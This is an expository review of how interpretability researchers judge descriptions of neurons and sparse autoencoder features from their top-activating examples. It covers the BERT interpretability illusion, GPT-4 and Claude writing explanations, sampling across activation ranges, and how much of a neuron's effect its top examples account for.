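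The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate models tended to have lower-scoring units, which agrees with the earlier finding that better networks are no easier to interpret.

DreamSim measures only whether images look alike. It has no access to the unit and does not identify a feature, yet it predicts human accuracy well. This suggests that the forced-choice task mostly measures how visibly the top images differ from the bottom ones. A unit could get a high score because its top images share an obvious background, even if the unit doesn't respond to that background.

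Other substitutes have the same limit. *AutoPsych* uses similarity models in an odd-one-out task to measure how consistent a unit's top-activating examples look. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures how clear and how similar a unit's example images look, and reports that its measures often did better than the participants in its user studies. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated how clearly sets of four generated images shared a meaning. A high rating shows that the images are easy to describe, but not that the description predicts the unit's response to an ordinary photograph.

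### Pointing and describing instead of choosing

Colin and colleagues propose two tasks in which participants cannot eliminate a wrong answer. They studied six vision transformers using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activations into directions that are each meant to represent one concept. They selected directions that mattered to a prediction on at least one of 559 sampled photographs, which avoids testing units that have little effect on the network's output.

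Participants saw nine real top images with heat maps, and one synthesised image. In the first task, they clicked where they thought the feature was in a new photograph. A heat map determined the score, which was 50 for a spot of average importance and 100 for the most important spot. In the second task, they described the feature in words, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions matched the top images and one another.

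The typical score for pointing ranged from 71 to 86, depending on the network, so the top images help people locate a feature. The highest-scoring network was trained on labelled images. The four newer general-purpose networks scored between 71 and about 80. Networks that scored well on pointing also tended to score well on description.

Clicking the correct location does not show that a person could predict how strongly the feature responds to a photograph, or which of two photographs it responds to more strongly. The correct location is also only estimated from heat maps, although a second way of calculating them ranked the networks in broadly the same order.

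Participants were most confident when describing features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, but DINOv2 had the lowest score for pointing and the least agreement between descriptions. Each person apparently found a clear explanation for its top images, but these explanations often differed.

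## Language-model units explained from their top examples

A unit's top-activating examples can suggest one clear meaning in one collection of text and a different but equally clear meaning in another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Later studies have used language models to write descriptions of units, and have added lower-ranked examples to catch descriptions that fit only the top ones.

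### One neuron in four collections of text

BERT's last layer produces 768 numbers for each sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as the activation of one neuron and ranked sentences by it. They ran the same model on all 624,712 sentences, which came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels.

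The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs, including one by Eric Clapton and one by Tears for Fears. Someone who saw only these questions would conclude that the neuron responds to song titles, or to questions of this form. The top sentences from the question-answering passages described events on particular dates, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took a business card from a pocket, a walkie-talkie from a coat and a document from a briefcase.

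To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for a pattern in each of many sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, and others contained the top ten along a random direction, which is a sum of all 768 neurons with randomly chosen weights. The rest contained random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not which kind of set each was.

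| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. The paper describes the first row as 25 neurons, but its counts for the separate collections also add up to 25, so the number of different neurons is probably smaller. At least one annotator saw a pattern in 52% of the random sets, so ten sentences can easily seem to have something in common.

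### Why the top sentences look alike

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the collections, to the way BERT arranges sentences, and to the annotators.

The four collections contain different kinds of language, and BERT represents them with noticeably different numbers. A linear classifier could use a sentence's 768 numbers to identify its collection with high accuracy. The sentences that score highest for a neuron in one collection may therefore have no counterpart in another.

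The strength of the activations often differed too. In 62% of the comparisons between two collections, every top-ten sentence from one collection activated the neuron more than any from the other. The ranges overlapped in the other 38%. Merging two collections without overlap would leave only one of the patterns in the top ten, with the other further down the ranking. Part of the illusion may therefore be a difference between strong and moderate activations.

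BERT also gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. Suppose a collection covers 200 subjects, and the sentences on each subject form a tight cluster. Along any direction, one cluster must lie furthest out, and its sentences will fill the top ten. Those sentences will share a subject even if the network never uses that direction to represent that subject. In a collection without that subject, sentences from a different cluster will fill the top ten.

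To test this, the researchers compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the whole collection. If all the top sentences came from one cluster, the two sets of similarities should overlap. The average overlap was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction, but both values are very low on a scale from 0 to 1, so the test does not establish that clustering explains most of the patterns.

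Some patterns may exist only in the annotators' imagination. One annotator reported 56 patterns per 100 directions and another reported 160.

A few unusual sentences could also have filled many of the top-ten lists. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others made up 48% of all top-ten entries, and one question about a rap lyric appeared in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion remained when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of sentences.

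### What the random directions show

The result for random directions is the most damaging because it removes the reason for treating a pattern as evidence about a neuron. Nobody expects a random mixture of 768 neurons to represent song titles, yet such mixtures produced patterns as often as real neurons did. The patterns were also about as strong, covering an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences, compared with 6.8 for real neurons.

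The comparison with random sentences cannot reveal this problem, because ranking would bring similar sentences together even if BERT's clusters were the whole explanation. A researcher who used only that comparison would see 80% against 14% and conclude that the neurons had clear meanings.

BERT's activations could still be meaningful despite this result. A network could represent a concept by a combination of neurons, in which case a single neuron would be no more meaningful than a random direction. The samples are also small, so a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points could have gone unnoticed. And a direction could be meaningful even if its top sentences show no pattern. The researchers point out that a direction that combines ten concepts might have one sentence about each in its top ten, and nobody would see what they had in common.

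Bolukbasi and colleagues found meanings that were more consistent across collections of text when they used the full range of activations. They divided each collection into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 words appeared in each fifth. The count rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, depending on the collection, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.6% of pairs, it rose steadily in all four collections or fell steadily in all four, which would almost never happen by chance. The words were mostly common ones such as "can", "is" and "was", so these trends are less striking than a list of questions about songs.

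### Descriptions written and scored by a language model

People cannot read the top sentences for every unit in a large model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read them and describe the units of GPT-2, a much smaller model. In *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) call the model under study the subject and the model that writes the description the explainer.

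The explainer receives the five passages that activate a neuron most, along with the activation for each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. To score the description, GPT-4 uses it to predict the neuron's activation for every token in new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Researchers usually take some of the new passages from the top of the activation ranking and some at random.

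OpenAI's summary of the same title reports descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. More than 1,000 of them, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, while the vast majority scored poorly. It describes most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting. It also warns that a description only records a correlation, so even a high-scoring one could fail on unfamiliar text.

A description can get a high score even if it misses most of the sentences that activate a neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on one sentence in 1,000, all about songs, 3 on one sentence in 50, all containing dates, and 0 on all others. The description "song titles" predicts 10 for sentences about songs and 0 for the rest. On five top sentences and five random ones, it gets a perfect score about 90% of the time, because the random sentences usually contain no date. If one of them does, the score is still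 0.98.

The correlation across all sentences is only 0.60. The description misses 20 of every 21 sentences that activate the neuron, and those missed sentences account for six-sevenths of its total activation. This is the problem with neuron 221 in a single collection, and a score based on top and random text would rarely reveal it.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests whether such descriptions identify the neurons that influence a model's behaviour. For most tasks, changing neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as changing neurons chosen at random. Changing neurons described as responding to numerical expressions had more effect, but still far less than changing neurons chosen by directly measuring how well their activations tracked the relevant tokens, so the descriptions had missed neurons with more influence.

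### Checking features at every level of activation

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, looked for more specific units with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. These directions are called SAE features.

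One SAE feature, from the set of 4,096 studied most closely, responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in this script, but it makes up 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. The description "Arabic script" fits 98% of tokens with an activation above 5, but only 25% of those that barely activate the feature. Even among these weak activations, Arabic script is about 190 times as common as in the training text, so they are not simply noise.

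Bricken and colleagues say that earlier work, including their own, had relied too heavily on top examples, which make many neurons with several meanings seem to have only one. So they divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from each. One of the researchers scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and sparse autoencoder features without knowing which kind of unit they came from. The score reflected how confident and specific the explanation was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the unit's effect on the output.

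The median score was 12 for intervals of SAE features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the annotator could not form a hypothesis. The explanations fitted strongly activating intervals better than weakly activating ones. Similarly, people predict the responses of image units less well when the test images are less extreme.

Bricken and colleagues also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write descriptions of the SAE features and neurons and use them to predict activations on new text. Half of the test examples came from across the activation intervals. They point out that mixing top and random text would mainly have tested whether Claude could tell a large activation from zero. Claude predicted the activations of the SAE features significantly better than those of the neurons.

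In 2024, Anthropic extended this work to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, note that testing a description on many examples requires a method that takes less compute than predicting the activation of every token. Anthropic rated how well a description fitted individual passages. Paulo and colleagues had people do the same on a four-point scale, from unrelated to a full description of the active tokens.

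### Top examples compared with the whole range

Paulo and colleagues had a language model describe more than 500 SAE features, each from 40 short passages that activated it. They compared descriptions based on passages taken from the top of the ranking, at random from all activating passages, and in equal numbers from different parts of the range.

Another model then tested each description on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 that did not activate the feature. In the detection test, the model judged whether a passage would activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it judged whether the marked words were the active ones. The embedding test measured how similar the description and the passage were in meaning, and is scored by AUC. The table shows the median scores; guessing would score 0.5.

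| Description | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Written from random activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Written from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Chosen at random | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Written for a randomly initialised SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 | not given |

Sampling the whole range raised scores by only two to four points on the first two tests, and top examples did best on the third, though Paulo and colleagues say the improvement was significant. Descriptions written from top examples were better at rejecting passages that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of the weakly activating ones, a trade-off that the medians don't show.

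Describing a feature from a sample of its whole range, rather than only its top examples, can help or hurt. For one feature, the top examples led to a description of buffers, things that separate or protect something. A sample of the whole range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the broader description raised detection accuracy from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the top examples were clearly about food and leftovers, and the description reached an accuracy of 0.89. The wider sample instead led to a description of prepositions and possession, which reached only 0.54.

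Which kind of error matters more depends on how often the unit is active. Suppose a unit activates on one passage in 1,000. A broad description that accepts 90% of the activating passages and 10% of the others is 90% accurate on a balanced test, but in ordinary text, fewer than 1% of the passages it accepts would activate the unit. A narrow description that accepts half of the activating passages and 0.1% of the others is only 75% accurate on the balanced test, yet about a third of the passages it accepts in ordinary text would activate the unit. The broad description is better for listing everything the unit might respond to, and the narrow one is better for finding passages where it is active.

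The bottom row of the table, a randomly initialised SAE, is the closest counterpart to the random directions in BERT because its features are also random directions. Descriptions of them scored barely above chance, whereas descriptions of trained SAE features scored well above it. Trained SAE features therefore did better than random directions, which BERT's neurons did not. However, Paulo and colleagues tested whether a description predicted activations on new passages, while the annotators in the BERT study only had to find something in common among ten sentences. Random directions in an SAE might still produce top examples that look convincing.

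In a related check, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's features responded to single tokens, such as "file" or "nature", but the researchers could not make much sense of the others. The clear meanings of the original model's features therefore did not come from patterns in the text alone.

### Other text and harder counterexamples

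Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing descriptions on several collections because of what they found with neuron 221. The collection can also determine which units a researcher can study. Paulo and colleagues found that, of 131,000 SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, 15% never activated in 10 million tokens of web text, compared with only 1% in text closer to the training data. Merging collections before ranking is not enough, since one may supply all the top examples. Writing the description from one collection and scoring it on another is a stricter check.

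The choice of counterexamples also matters. If a unit responds to "bank" only when it means the side of a river, the description "the word bank" will still score well against random passages, because very few of them contain the word. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the work by Paulo and colleagues, therefore suggested taking counterexamples from passages that activate similar SAE features.

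*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines several of these precautions. The explainer receives up to ten top examples and five more from each quarter of the activation range. The descriptions are then tested on new articles, using passages from every quarter, random passages where the feature is inactive, and passages where a similar feature is active. Two language models write descriptions and test each other's, so a description is less likely to score well just because its writer and tester share a misunderstanding. The paper applies the procedure to the 100 features whose removal harms the model most and to 100 chosen at random, so the results do not depend only on features that were easy to explain.

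Distinguishing the features a unit relies on from traits that correlate with them still requires changing the input. *LINE* (2026), a method for describing image neurons, does this with an image editor. Removing the volcano from a picture lowered the activation of a "volcano" neuron almost to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for a "steam train" neuron. These edits show that the object mattered in those pictures, but they do not rule out a second kind of image that activates the neuron moderately, analogous to the dated sentences in the example above.

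### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its top examples

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested whether weak activations affect a network's output enough to matter. They used ResNet-50, an image network, setting one neuron's activation to zero at a time and recording how accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet images. The loss is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

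They defined the neuron's impact on an image as

impact = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2,

where each change compares the intact network with the network without the neuron, as a share of the total accuracy or loss over all images. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and added up the sizes of the impacts, ignoring whether they were positive or negative. The last column below, calculated from their results, compares the average impact of an image in the group with that of an average image.

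| Top-activating images included | Share of total impact | Impact per image, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.26% | 8.6 times |
| 100 | 1.5% | 7.6 times |
| 1,000 | 10.2% | 5.1 times |
| 5,000 | 31.4% | 3.1 times |
| 25,000 | 77.5% | 1.5 times |

A top image has much more impact than an ordinary one, but top images are so few that they account for very little of what the neuron does. Their share is somewhat larger in the last group of layers, but even there the top 100 images account for only 2% of the impact. MILAN, the earlier system that describes neurons from their top images, uses 15 of them.

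The lower activations can also have a different meaning. Neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Descriptions based on its top images mention only the snow. Neuron 140 responds to birds at every activation level, although the kinds of bird change with the level.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to all its activations. For neuron 136, the sum includes snowmobiles, skis and sleds as well as dogs. In the last group of layers, predictions from these sums had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations on new images, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. A correlation of 0.38 still explains only about 14% of the variation. When the researchers replaced the neuron's real activations with the predictions, the network's output was closer to the original than when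 they used the neuron's average, but the improvement was only 7% of the maximum possible.

The impact measure also depends on how close the network's top class scores are. Removing one neuron can change the predicted class only if two classes have similar scores, so images with moderate activations may count for more because they are harder to classify.

These results may not apply to SAE features. ResNet-50's neurons affect the output on many kinds of image, but a feature that is active in fewer than one passage in 1,000 can affect only those passages. Bricken and colleagues found that most of the Arabic feature's total activation came from Arabic text, even though many of its weak activations came from other text. In their one-layer model, stronger activations also have larger effects on the output.

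Some units are easier to describe by their effects than by the inputs that activate them. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls these two kinds of description output-based and input-based. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists both top-activating inputs and interventions as ways to interpret a sparse autoencoder feature. Paulo and colleagues found one feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple trait in common, so it would look meaningless from its top examples alone. In general, features that were hard to describe from their inputs were slightly easier to describe from their effects.

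### From hidden units to a classifier's score

Training gives a classifier's output score a defined meaning, but nothing in training required a hidden unit like neuron 136 to stand for either snow or dogs. Training raises the "dog" score on images labelled as dogs and lowers it on others, so the score should follow the presence of dogs over much of its range. Anyone with labelled images can check this by calculating the AUC, without first guessing a name for the score.

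However, the label does not determine which features the classifier uses. The classifiers that mistook empty feeders for hummingbirds also had outputs with a defined meaning. Clear pictures of birds might get the highest hummingbird scores, and pictures of feeders only moderate ones. The top examples would then not reveal the role of the feeder, just as they did not reveal the dogs.

The advice to use several collections also applies to classifiers. The top photographs for "boat" might show beaches in a collection of holiday pictures and cranes in a collection of harbour pictures, and both patterns could come from the collections rather than the classifier. A researcher could also test random directions by ranking the same photographs by random mixtures of the last layer's activations and seeing how often people find patterns as striking as the beaches. The boats themselves should not count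 as a finding, because training makes them likely to appear at the top.

The finding that top examples account for little of a unit's effect probably applies even more strongly to a classifier's output score. In a two-class model with probability *p*, a small change in the logit changes the probability at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. A feature that raises every logit by the same small amount therefore changes the probability about 25 times as much at the decision boundary as at 0.99, and it changes the predicted class only near the boundary.

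Sampling the whole range helps only if the sample includes these close cases, where a classifier may use traits it ignores elsewhere. Sampling from ten groups with equal numbers of images, like those of Paulo and colleagues, would find few close cases for a very confident classifier, because nearly all the images in every group could be far from the boundary. Sampling from equal intervals of the score, as Bricken and colleagues did for activations, would include borderline images even if they are rare. For a classifier with more than two classes, the intervals should divide the gap between the two highest logits.
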